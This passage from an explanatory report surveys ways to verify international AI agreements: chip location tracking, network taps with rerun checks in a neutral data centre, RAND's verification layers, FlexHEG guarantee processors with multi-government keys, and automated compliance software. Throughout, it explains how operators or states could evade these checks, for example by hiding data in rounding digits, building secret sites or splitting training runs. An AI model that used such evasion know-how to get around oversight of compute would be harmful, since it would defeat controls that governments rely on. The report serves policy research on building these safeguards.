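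Buyers could also gain from being able to prove where their chips are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that reliable location reports would let owners show that they had not passed chips on to restricted users, and could make export controls less burdensome. Six companies wrote to Congress in support of the Act because they expected it to bring faster export approvals and larger sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. For a Malaysian company that would otherwise face a long wait for a licence or get no chips at all, a timed signal may be a reasonable trade-off.

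That bargain depends on Washington keeping its side. The June amendment asks the Secretary to recommend ways to loosen export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but does not require any loosening. The buyer would accept ongoing technical checks in return for a political promise it cannot enforce.

DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a government mandate for location checks would make customers doubt American technology, even where they might accept such checks for commercial reasons. A less intrusive design might help. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes one in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm one another's presence. The seller learns that a group of chips is still together, but not exactly where it is. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to beat this check.

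### Foster's operating licence

The Chip Security Act would help the government find diverted chips but would not disable them. Once a chip is in China, American officials can prosecute the smugglers or cut off a supplier, but the new owner can keep using the chip. Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

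If the mechanism worked, a smuggled chip would be worth much less, and officials would have less need to find out why a chip had stopped responding. But whoever issued the licences could also refuse one to a law-abiding buyer during an unrelated trade dispute. Supporters of the current bill have tried to reassure foreign customers by pointing out that it does not require a kill switch. One of its sponsors is now proposing something that could work much like one, which gives Beijing a better argument against American chips than it had when it summoned Nvidia in 2025.

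## Checking what a data centre computes

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Rivals that wanted to limit AI development, or only to warn each other about it, would need to know what their data centres were computing.

Daley uses the example of an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance, because it would require less of the two governments than a limit would. Both could keep developing AI, and each would get some warning of what the other was building. He thinks the bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to last, since a government that expected a permanent advantage would have no reason to give its rival notice.

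Each government also distrusts the other's chips. If the chips reported on their own work, as in remote attestation, the verifier would have to rely on whoever made them. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues described a way to avoid this by recording the data passing between the chips and checking it somewhere else.

### Recording the work and rerunning it

AI chips work in groups called pods. Nvidia, for example, sells a rack-sized machine with 72 chips. A large training run needs many pods, which have to exchange data, and a device on the cable between them can record that data. One version of this scheme would rerun a random sample of the work to check it.

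1. Inspectors from both countries check the hardware in a declared data centre, including its cables, and install cameras and seals that would reveal tampering.
2. Devices on the network record everything that enters or leaves each pod. The operator keeps the full record, and the verifier receives only cryptographic commitments to it.
3. The verifier picks segments of the record at random. The operator encrypts the data for those segments and sends it to a neutral data centre, which the two countries have built and guard together.
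4. Computers there check the data against the commitments, rerun the work and test it against the agreed rules.
5. The neutral data centre releases the verdict and deletes the data.

The commitments prevent the operator from rewriting the record once it knows which segments the verifier has chosen.

The network devices are much simpler than AI chips, so older factories could make them, and the two countries could build or inspect them together. Harack and colleagues think the devices might be ready after several months of focused work, whereas a new function inside AI chips would take years to reach enough machines. If the countries could not agree on one device, each could install its own and a neutral party could add a third, with an alarm that would go off if the devices' commitments differed.

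But the neutral data centre has the same problem of untrusted chips. It needs advanced chips to rerun AI work at a reasonable speed, and it relies on confidential computing to keep each side's secrets from the other. A hidden flaw in the chips could leak a model or produce a false verdict. The countries would at least have far fewer chips to worry about, all under joint guard, and they could cut the building off from outside networks. Doing so would make it harder for a flawed chip to send anything out, but also harder for either government to monitor the building from a distance. Harack and colleagues say the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they call the neutral data centre "a major crux for the future of AI verification".

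Even if all the equipment works, the scheme can check only rules that software can test. It may not be able to check work in which an AI system uses the internet, as many now do, because the verifier cannot reproduce the outside world's responses and data can enter and leave through the connection. An operator might also smuggle data past the network devices by hiding it in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like rounding error.

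### How many checks are enough

Suppose that 1% of the segments in the record are false, meaning that rerunning them would give a different result. The chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the data centre. Under the standards used in the earlier example of two AI developers, 69 checks would deter cheating if the gain from cheating was modest, and about 225 would deter it if the gain was large.

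However, 1% of a large country's computing is a lot. For a state with a million AI chips, it is enough to run 10,000 chips for a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, is concerned with any use of thousands of chips for several months. A secret run on 5,000 chips for three months would take up 0.125% of this state's annual capacity. With 300 checks spread across the year's work, the verifier would have a 31% chance of finding the run. It would need about 2,400 checks for a 95% chance. The more chips a country has, the more checks it takes to find a secret run of a given size.

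Honest work can also fail a check because AI chips do not always round numbers the same way, so the parties have to agree on how closely a rerun must match. If 0.1% of honest segments fall outside the agreed margin, an honest operator has a 26% chance of at least one mismatch over 300 checks. If the verifier waits for two mismatches before making an accusation, the chance of a false alarm drops to under 4%, but the chance of catching an operator with 1% false segments also drops, to about 84%. The two governments would have to choose which combination of false alarms and missed violations to accept.

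Even a perfect match shows only that the chips did the declared work. The verifier also needs to know that they had no time for anything else. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) in a 30-day month. If the operator accounts for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 could go to a secret project. The operator could also hide another 700,000 by overstating how long the declared work took, if the verifier can estimate that time only to within 10%. The RAND paper lists improving such estimates as one of the problems researchers still have to solve.

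### Six layers of verification

The RAND paper, also from July 2025, combines network recording with five other layers of verification. Three of the six layers are technical, and the other three depend on people. Mauricio Baker and his co-authors drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and they released the paper before formal peer review.

| Layer | How it works | What it leaves unproved |
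|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips log their own work for confidential analysis | That the chips' makers and suppliers are honest |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | That the devices cover every connection |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and other sensors estimate how much the chips did, and trusted computers rerun some of the declared work | That the margin of error hides no other work |
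| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations confidentially | That silence means compliance |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | That nobody is lying convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | That an agency is reporting its findings honestly to other states |

Baker and his co-authors argue that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own. They also say a cheating party could probably get around the technical layers until research on them makes substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small group of loyal employees.

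Using several layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the three technical layers misses a violation 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But all three fail together if the violation happens in a data centre the state never declared, because the site has no network taps or sensors and nobody receives its chips' logs. A government planning to cheat would therefore have good reason to build a secret site, and better checks at declared sites would make that option more attractive.

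### Finding an undeclared site

A state can't easily prove that it has no data centres beyond those it opens to inspection. The RAND paper therefore treats searching for undeclared computing and checking declared work as separate tasks.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to search for data centres without the suspected state's permission, and how the state might evade each one. Satellites can detect the heat from a large data centre, but its owner could build it underground and pump the heat into a lake or the sea. Unusual electricity use could expose a site unless the state put it inside a power plant. Customs and bank records could reveal large chip purchases, but a state could buy through shell companies, make its own chips or use old ones.

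*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. If inspectors know how many chips the factories have made and where most of them are, the number missing limits how much computing a state can hide. Tracking also helps when a violator splits a training run among many small sites, none of which looks suspicious alone.

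An initial count of China's chips would have to include those from its own factories, which foreign inspectors could not verify without access, and those that smugglers brought in before any agreement. The estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 would be enough for 28 simultaneous secret runs of 5,000 chips each. Unless China declared those chips or inspectors found them, better monitoring of new production would not rule out a large violation.

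### The 2026 pilots

Two companies are now trying to build parts of these systems, and Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes both projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says it is building a pilot system to rerun AI work, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a computer's memory, which a neutral data centre would need to delete each side's secrets.

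Lucid Computing, a startup, is operating a test site with racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. According to Amodo, a government-funded team is trying to defeat the checks, has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. That would be a good way to get evidence that doesn't depend on the people who built the checks. However, Amodo's post reports no results from either project, such as how often the checks caught cheating or raised false alarms, or how much they slowed the machines down.

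Both companies benefit if governments want this technology, so for now their descriptions are evidence of what they are building, but not of how well it works. Even if the method does well in tests on a few racks, it might not work across thousands of chips in a hostile state's data centre.

### Inspectors in place of instruments

An agreement might not have to wait for this technology. Scher and Thiergart find that most of the methods they review need years of research, but that physical inspection can often replace them. For example, a chip needs a secure key to report its own location, but inspectors can instead visit a data centre, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure nobody removes them. Inspectors could start immediately if the host government let them in.

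Inspectors could limit what a data centre can do without looking at its software. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, but answering questions in text requires little communication with the outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Each group could still serve customers, but the groups could not efficiently join in a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables and keep monitoring them. The operator would be unable to use its chips together for other large projects, including ones the agreement allowed.

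In these cases, verification depends on political access instead of technique. Wasil and colleagues likewise classify inspections as methods that need the suspected state's permission. Getting that permission was the main obstacle in the test-ban talks, and it would be an obstacle for the Oxford scheme too, since inspectors have to check the building before anyone can rely on the network devices. With the devices, inspectors would need to see the machines around the secret work instead of the work itself, which might make their visits easier to accept.

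### When a check reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use the transparency-security trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. In Daley's summary of their argument, a rival could use what it learned from inspections against the inspected state in a later crisis or war. If exposing cheating requires more access than the inspected state can safely give, the two sides cannot reach an agreement, even if both want restraint.

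Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his regime protected itself. Obstruction can therefore have a motive other than hiding weapons, so it is hard for the other side to interpret.

Daley places data centres between two older verification problems, missile silos and fermenters. Missile silos are large, fixed and separate from civilian life, so a satellite can count them without revealing much else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it can expose trade secrets. A large data centre is visible from outside like a silo, but the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency at different times.

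Daley argues that better analysis can make this problem worse. Even if the verifier receives only brief statements that a data centre is complying, their timing may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and gaps between them how reliable its machines are. An analyst could combine these clues with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to estimate how fast a country could expand its AI programme. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems might extract from data that its rival has stored.

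An inspected state that fears such inferences releases less data. This leaves the verifier less certain, and opponents of the agreement in the verifier's country use the uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the inspected state's fear.

Better analysis of inspection data can make an agreement impossible, as an invented scale of access from 0 to 100 illustrates. Suppose the verifier needs access of 40 to detect a violation and the inspected state will tolerate up to 60. Any level from 40 to 60 would work. Better analysis then lets the verifier detect violations with access of only 30, but it also reveals so much more from the same data that the state will tolerate only 25, so no level works for both. If the state's limit had fallen to 45 instead, the range of workable levels would have shrunk from 20 points to 15. If it had fallen only to 55, the range would have grown to 25.

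Daley's argument therefore shows that a stronger monitor can reduce the room for agreement, but not that it usually will. During the Cold War, monitoring from outside a rival's borders made some arms treaties workable. Intelligence agencies were going to watch Soviet missiles with or without a treaty, so signing one did not expose the missiles further. Harack and colleagues point out more generally that a check does not harm security if the other side already knows everything it would reveal. Daley's feedback loop applies only to the additional information an agreement would reveal.

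The Oxford paper argues that privacy-preserving computation can keep that addition small. In the neutral data centre, software examines the operator's actual data but releases only the verdict. Both sides can review the code before it runs, although the verifier keeps some of its test material secret. This should raise the level of access that the inspected state can tolerate on the invented scale, because most of the data the software examines never reaches the rival.

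Even a yes-or-no verdict can reveal something about a secret model. Twenty such answers are enough to pick out one possibility among about a million, so a verifier that could choose its questions freely might learn a good deal. If the software tests only the agreed rules, an honest operator will pass nearly every time and the answers will reveal little. But it is hard to make sure that a secret test checks only those rules. Harack and colleagues suggest testing the tests, and admit that this can never be perfect.

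Verification could also reveal where an army keeps its AI chips, which it would not want a rival to know. For military computers, Harack and colleagues suggest putting the chips in shipping containers, which both sides would inspect before the owner moved them to secret locations. Sensors would then keep reporting that nobody had opened the containers. But the rival could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake and work out where each container was from the exact moment its sensors reacted. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, and they call the whole idea highly speculative.

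The Oxford case is more convincing for the contents of a computation, such as a model's weights or training data, because encryption and joint control can keep these from the verifier. Patterns such as timing, scale and location can be visible even when the contents are secret, and for these Daley's case is more convincing. Operators could hide some patterns by sending reports on a fixed schedule whether or not the chips were busy. The search for undeclared sites would be harder to make private, since inspectors would have to see a military base to check it for hidden chips.

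Daley does not reject privacy-preserving methods. He wants any agreement to meet a standard he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected state can check for itself what the verifier has collected, kept and disclosed. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but thinks it is unproven that a whole monitoring system could meet the standard against a hostile state.

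### What the negotiators would still have to decide

Harack and colleagues are optimistic about the technology, but they leave several choices to governments.

One question is how much certainty to require. In one thought experiment, a perfect verification system covers 80% of a country's AI hardware, and its rival must decide how much to worry about the other 20%. The proposed answer depends on why the governments made the agreement. Two governments that wanted only general warning of each other's progress might accept the gap, but a government that feared one secret model could decide a war probably would not. The governments would also have to decide whether the agreement covered older chips and the graphics cards in gaming computers, which are less capable but far more numerous.

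Each country would feel safer with the neutral data centre on its own soil than on the other's, so Harack and colleagues favour a third country. They add that each side might want the right to wipe or destroy the machines if someone attacked the building. This would protect its secrets, but would also let a government that was about to fail a check destroy the evidence. The negotiators would have to decide in advance whether to treat that as a breach.

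The two sides also disagree about timing. The verifier wants results quickly, before a cheat can benefit from a forbidden model, while the operator may prefer to wait until its data is less sensitive. Daley warns that a check comes too late to serve as a warning if it exposes a secret run only after the state has trained and copied the model, and he would require checks during training. Harack and colleagues offer another option, in which the data centre encrypts the finished model with a key from each country, so the operator can't use it until the verifier releases its key. This removes the advantage of cheating quickly, but it also lets the verifier delay a permitted model for unrelated political reasons.

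Finally, the governments have to decide what happens when the software cannot reach a clear verdict. A human assessor could look at the data and consider circumstances the rules do not cover, but nobody can wipe an assessor's memory like a computer's. Harack and colleagues suggest letting the assessor report only one bit, compliant or not, and then barring them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. For the most sensitive cases, they consider having assessors live and work in isolation for years, though they doubt this would usually be workable. The two governments would have to agree on an assessor and rely on the judgement and discretion of someone who could never explain the verdict.

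## Chips that enforce agreed rules

A neutral data centre and a human assessor both depend on people whom rival governments will accept. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) proposal, set out in three linked reports in April 2025, would move much of their work to a secure processor attached to every AI chip. The processor would check the chip's computations against agreed rules and could stop any that broke them. This is the most ambitious attempt to replace trust with technology, because the same device would both detect violations and respond to them.

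### The parts of the device

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small computer, called the guarantee processor, that stores and applies the rules. In the most secure design, it controls an interlock, a gate on the only path by which data and instructions can enter or leave the AI chip. The chip's maker has less need to explain how the chip works inside, because the processor can observe everything going in and out. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for the interlock is the network card, which connects the chip to the rest of the data centre and which other companies can already replace with their own.

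A sealed enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip. Fine wires run through its walls, and drilling through the walls changes the wires' electrical properties. When sensors register the change, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign reports. A stricter version also destroys the AI chip, for example by discharging a capacitor into it. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests avoiding the need for a battery by deriving the key from measurements of the enclosure itself, so that a damaged enclosure produces the wrong key.

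Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. It could still go off by mistake. If that happened in one enclosure in a thousand each year, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose 100 chips a year.

The design would be public, and states would compare random samples of the finished processors with it, although nobody can fully check a chip without destroying it. Rivals that could not agree on one processor could each supply their own, and the device would run only when both processors produced the same output. Someone would have to corrupt both processors to pass off forbidden work as permitted, but either side could shut the device down by corrupting its own. Adding a third processor and taking a majority vote would solve this if the two sides could agree on who should make the third one.

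### A permitted run and a forbidden one

Suppose a rule bars anyone from using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and a developer plans a run of 8 × 10^25. Petrie and Aarne's method would count the operations roughly as follows.

1. The operator turns the chips off and on again to clear their memory, and each guarantee processor sets its count to zero.
2. The processors exchange encryption keys, so that only approved chips can read one another's data.
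3. Each processor counts the operations its own chip performs. It can also repeat a random sample of them to check that the chip did the work the developer declared.
4. When a chip sends data to another, its processor attaches a list with the count for every chip whose work could have influenced that data. The receiving processor merges the list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip.
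5. At the end, the processors sign a statement that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations. The exact number stays private.

The lists prevent double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, then with a single running total A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate entries for A and B give the correct total of 3,000.

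A run of 10^27 operations would start the same way, but the processors would halt it at 10^26, a tenth of the way through. The developer might then save the partly trained model and feed it into a "new" run as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose holding back large amounts of outside data for perhaps three months unless an auditor has vouched for it. Reaching 10^27 this way would then take ten stages with nine waits between them, or more than two years. Honest developers with new data would also have to find an auditor or wait.

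Developers could also get around the limit by training several smaller models separately and combining them as specialists in one system. Petrie and colleagues concede the chips would have no straightforward way to detect this. They expect such a system to perform worse than its total size suggests, and would set the limits cautiously to allow for it.

The processor can enforce only rules about the computation itself. It can count operations, but it cannot determine whether someone using a model to search for security flaws in software means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

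### After detection

States could use the same hardware for two kinds of agreement. Under an evidence-only agreement, the chips report which computations they run, and governments have to respond to violations. Under an enforced agreement, the chips themselves block forbidden computations.

Fred Iklé, whom DiNanno quoted in Geneva, pointed to the weakness of relying on evidence alone in the title of a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?* Better detection will not deter a government that expects nothing worse than protests if it is caught.

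Chips that block violations appear to answer Iklé's concern that governments may not respond to the violations they detect. If the chips halt a training run at 10^26 operations, no government needs the political will to respond. For any violation that the rules cover and the processors can observe, the chance of a response is close to 100%. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that an agreement has to prevent violations as well as deter them, because AI could cause a catastrophe so severe that punishing the violator afterwards would be pointless.

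A state determined to cheat, however, would try to defeat the device or use chips without one. Other governments would then have to discover the violation and decide how to respond, as in Iklé's day, and they might be in a worse position to act. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a state that catches its rival cheating can lift its own restraint immediately if the agreement only provides evidence. Under an enforced agreement, that state's own chips would still block the restricted work. If the cheat had found a software flaw that freed many of its chips at once, and also held a key needed to change the rules, it could refuse to sign a change and leave everyone else restricted.

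For this reason, the same study concludes that evidence-only agreements would probably be more stable. This conclusion carries considerable weight because two of the people who designed the enforcement reached it. They also see advantages in blocking. It would make a sudden collapse into an unrestricted race less likely, and it would be the safer choice if a few hours of cheating could give one side a decisive lead, though they do not currently find that scenario plausible.

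Their case that either kind of agreement could last rests on a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth *U*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let *d* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first wins if it does not. Breaking the agreement doesn't pay as long as

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

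With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, the agreement holds if *w* is below 0.74. Faster detection lowers *w* by shortening the cheat's head start. But even with instant detection, *w* would be about 0.5 between equal rivals, and the agreement would then fail if *U* exceeded about 2.2. The study estimates that *U* would be between 2 and 10 for states that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity. Its figure of 1.5 is a compromise between that range and near-indifference to further gains. A government that put *U* at 5 would keep to the agreement under instant detection only if it thought the chance of catastrophe, *d*, was above 60%.

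Automatic blocking requires governments to agree on what to forbid before anyone has broken a rule, but some proposals would leave part of that decision until later. For example, a government might claim to have lost chips that it had moved to a secret site, and other governments would then want to disable them. A "stop" message would not work, because the chips' owner could intercept it. The reliable method is an operating licence that expires unless renewed, which carries the same risk of abuse as the licence Foster has proposed.

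One safeguard would be to let any of several governments issue a valid licence, so that a chip would be disabled only if all of them refused. With five issuers, a cheat with one ally among them could keep its chips running. Iklé's problem would then return in full, since all five would have to agree on the evidence and on whether to act.

### Five keys

If five governments each hold a key for signing changes to the rules, the guarantee processor counts the valid signatures from different keyholders on each update and installs it if there are enough. Petrie and Aarne set out this check in about 30 lines of code, but choosing how many signatures to require is harder.

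If the processor requires all five governments to sign a rule change, each has a veto. Each can block a rule aimed at it alone, but the government most willing to take risks can also stop the others from tightening the limits. If three signatures are enough, any three governments can bind the other two, for instance by restricting a type of chip used mainly by one of those two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* expects major states to insist on a veto.

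Requiring all five governments to sign an update makes forgery less likely than requiring only three, but makes it more likely that lost keys will prevent any further rule changes. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost, independently of the others. The chance that a thief can forge an update is about 3 in 10 million if it takes five keys, and about 0.12% if it takes three. The chance that nobody can change the rules any more is about 23% if all five governments must sign, and 0.12% if three are enough.

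A government can't decide from these figures whether to accept being outvoted. The figures also assume that the keyholders are independent, and three allied governments would not be.

The rules would also need an expiry date. Otherwise an operator could ignore a stricter update and keep using the old rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor might block the chip unless it received a new update about every three months. If the governments could not agree on the next update in time, every chip in the system would stop. The designers would therefore let some of the keyholders extend the old rules, and would have to decide how many are enough.

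| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who can keep the old rules in force | Who can stop every chip by refusing to extend them |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any one government | Only all five together |
| Three | Any three | Any three |
| Five | Only all five together | Any one government |

The basic design requires all five keyholders to sign a new rule but only a majority to extend an old one. If one signature were enough for an extension, a government could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed all five signatures, a government that had learned to bypass the device could withhold its signature and disable its rivals' chips while its own kept working.

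Emergencies make the choice harder. Suppose researchers find a flaw that lets operators run forbidden work. If all five governments must approve the repair, a government exploiting the flaw could block it. Even after all five had signed, an operator could delay installing the repair until its current version expired, which might be almost three months later. Shorter expiry periods would speed up repairs but give governments more chances to delay an extension.

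Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different changes, such as a small majority to adjust a number within an agreed range and a larger one to replace the whole system. Urgent repairs could have their own low threshold, but someone would have to decide what counts as a repair. If new training methods made smaller models dangerous, one government might see lowering the limit from 10^26 operations to 10^25 as closing a loophole, while another might see it as a new restriction.

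### Leaving the agreement

If an agreement only requires evidence of compliance, a state can leave by no longer providing that evidence, and the others will notice at once. Leaving an agreement enforced by chips is harder, because the state's chips will still block the work it now wants to do.

A state that leaves the agreement also keeps a valid key. If every change needs all five states' signatures, the other four cannot change the rules on their own chips, or even remove the departed state's key from the list, without its consent. If three signatures are enough, they can remove the key, but the departed state's chips remain bound by rules on which it no longer has a vote. Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw after giving notice, and the negotiators would have to decide whether the chips should allow this too.

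Eventually, a state with its own chip factories could leave the agreement by making chips without the device. No software on existing chips could prevent this, though the other states would have some time to react while it built up a stock of new ones. Governments would have to keep negotiating over which new chips needed the device, and would rely on registers and factory inspections to enforce what they agreed. Hardware enforcement would therefore depend on an ordinary agreement about manufacturing, with the same problems of trust and access that the hardware was supposed to reduce.

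Older chips would be outside the system from the start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes counting and registering them, fitting the device to some, and exempting the graphics cards in home computers. The rest would gradually become less important. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an old generation of chips stops being useful for training the most advanced models 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one comes out.

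The rules could also forbid chips with the device from releasing an advanced model to chips without it, which would keep the best models off old hardware. But this protection is easier to defeat than a limit on training, because a large secret training run would take thousands of compromised chips, while one compromised device might be enough to steal a finished model.

### Abuse of the device

Mauricio Baker and his co-authors at RAND warn that verification of AI agreements needs guardrails against abuse and the concentration of power. Their warning applies especially to chips that can block work. A government that can stop dangerous training runs on every chip could also stop its critics or commercial rivals from using AI, and it would need far fewer officials than older forms of censorship require.

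The FlexHEG designers acknowledge a significant potential for abuse and propose several safeguards. They would put the device only on specialised AI chips, not on personal phones or computers. They would prefer that several states control it rather than one. If the chips only supply evidence, an operator would always know what it was proving and could refuse an illegal demand, although its government might still punish it for refusing.

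They also suggest a baseline that no later update could take away. For example, a small group of chips with slow connections to the outside could run any program, whatever the keyholders decided. But nobody could force owners to install a correction to the baseline, so a mistake in it might be permanent.

Sharing the keys protects the five governments from one another, but it does much less for people whom all of them would like to restrict. A company or a group of dissidents has no key, and if the governments agree on a bad rule, the chips will enforce it everywhere.

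David Dalrymple, one of the four designers, originally proposed a version that would have given individuals more protection. The chips would have enforced the rules without reporting to anyone, and no authority would have needed to know who owned them or where they were. Fixed limits on future rules would have prevented governments from adding surveillance later. Petrie and colleagues judged this infeasible, at least for early versions. Nobody could yet trust the enclosure enough to do without inspections, and inspectors need a register of owners and locations. A ban on future surveillance rules would also need a definition of terms such as "backdoor" precise enough for software to apply. Even if engineers could write one, governments with the power to set the rules might not agree to limit that power.

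### What exists so far

Several of the parts already exist. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under the main American standard for tamper protection. Nobody had publicly broken them, although someone had broken an older IBM model. Open-source designs for security processors also existed, as did network cards that encrypt data as it passes through. A FlexHEG prototype took detailed measurements of a chip's power use, which is much simpler than controlling the chip's data.

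The 2026 projects, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and Amodo's pilot, have added ways to observe AI chips but not to enforce agreed rules on them. No rival governments have agreed to hold keys to one another's chips.

In the 2025 reports, the combined system was still a research plan. Its designers needed an enclosure that could protect an AI chip while letting out up to 1,200 watts of heat. They also needed a reliable way to record every operation across a large cluster, and software to check those records against the rules. Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, and that it could be deployed in two to four years if it was easy to add to existing machines.

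Building the device into the AI chips themselves would be more secure but slower. They estimated that such chips would displace the others in advanced AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work, or between 2029 and 2033 on the same starting date. They were aiming for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres companies were planning to build. Only the faster and less secure versions had much chance of meeting that target.

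The designers also raise the greatest technical doubt. Petrie and Aarne write that states can probably break the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. If that cost is high, a state might still steal a model but could not afford to unlock enough chips for a large training run. If it is low, rivals relying on the devices would need frequent inspections to check that nobody had opened them.

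## Software that checks compliance with legal rules

Legislatures write most legal duties for AI developers in ordinary language, for people to interpret, so a chip that counts operations can't enforce them. Automated compliance checking uses a program, increasingly an AI model, to determine from a developer's logs and documents whether it has followed a rule. For example, if a law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, a program could compare the dates in the incident log with the dates of the reports.

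Researchers have worked for decades on software that checks compliance with legal rules, according to *CTRAG* (2026). The earliest tools relied on expert knowledge entered by hand. Researchers still struggle to put legal provisions into a form a machine can process, and to interpret complex requirements. Language models make the reading easier because they can process a safety report written in plain prose, but they can't determine what an unclear law was meant to require.

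### Cheaper and faster checks

Cost is the main argument for automation. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites California's estimate that companies would initially spend about $55 billion to comply with the state's consumer privacy law. O'Keefe and Frazier expect future AI systems to do much compliance work. For AI regulation, that would include running safety evaluations, looking for weaknesses in other models, writing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators. But AI agents could not guard a data centre or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a release.

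Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, makes the stronger claim that automation will bring compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain. They say they generally take opposite sides on how strictly to regulate AI, so their shared conclusion is less likely to reflect a preference for more or less regulation.

Software can also check continuously. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that an annual audit may find a violation months after it began, whereas a program that reads the logs all day could catch it almost at once, often before it does any harm. Officials would have less discretion as well. If a regulator and a developer run the same published program on the same records, they should get the same answer, which makes it harder for an official to favour one company. Language models are less reliable in this respect, because they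 can answer the same question differently on different occasions.

Current tools still make many mistakes. Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, tested their own system, which reads companies' answers to a questionnaire and looks for gaps in their compliance with the EU AI Act. On nine AI systems, it scored 0.831 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of real gaps it found with the share of its reported gaps that were real. If the two shares were equal, it would miss about one real gap in six, and about one in six of the gaps it reported would be false. The best of four alternatives scored 0.533. Driouich and colleagues envisage human experts working alongside their system.

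The tool also relies on what companies write about themselves. A developer that describes a safeguard it never built could pass the check, so a regulator would still need inspections, signed logs or employees willing to speak up.

### Laws that wait for the software

O'Keefe and Frazier propose that some AI laws should take effect only once software can do most of the compliance work. They call this an automatability trigger and illustrate it with a bill against exporting the weights of models that would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify such models. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model, wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and produce a summary for a person to review. O'Keefe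 and Frazier offer these figures only as examples.

When dangerous models are rare, even a test with a 1% error rate can be wrong about a large share of the models it flags. Suppose regulators test 1,000 models and 10 are dangerous. The test would probably catch all 10, but it would also flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so about half of the models it flagged would be harmless.

It would also be hard to show that a test was this good. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, its developers would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and catch every one. Human experts would first have to identify those models using the slow and expensive methods that the test is supposed to replace, and there may never be 300 dangerous models to find.

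The sample bill leaves the finding to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion". A Secretary who opposed the law could keep rejecting the available tests, and one who supported it could accept a weak test. Officials would have less discretion over individual models but a great deal over when the law took effect. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law might come too late if dangerous abilities developed before the software to detect them. They also warn that someone could use the test to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

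They suggest that if a company used approved software properly, regulators could inspect the company less often or presume that it had complied unless someone showed otherwise. A company that gave the software misleading information would lose this protection.

### A rule that a machine can apply

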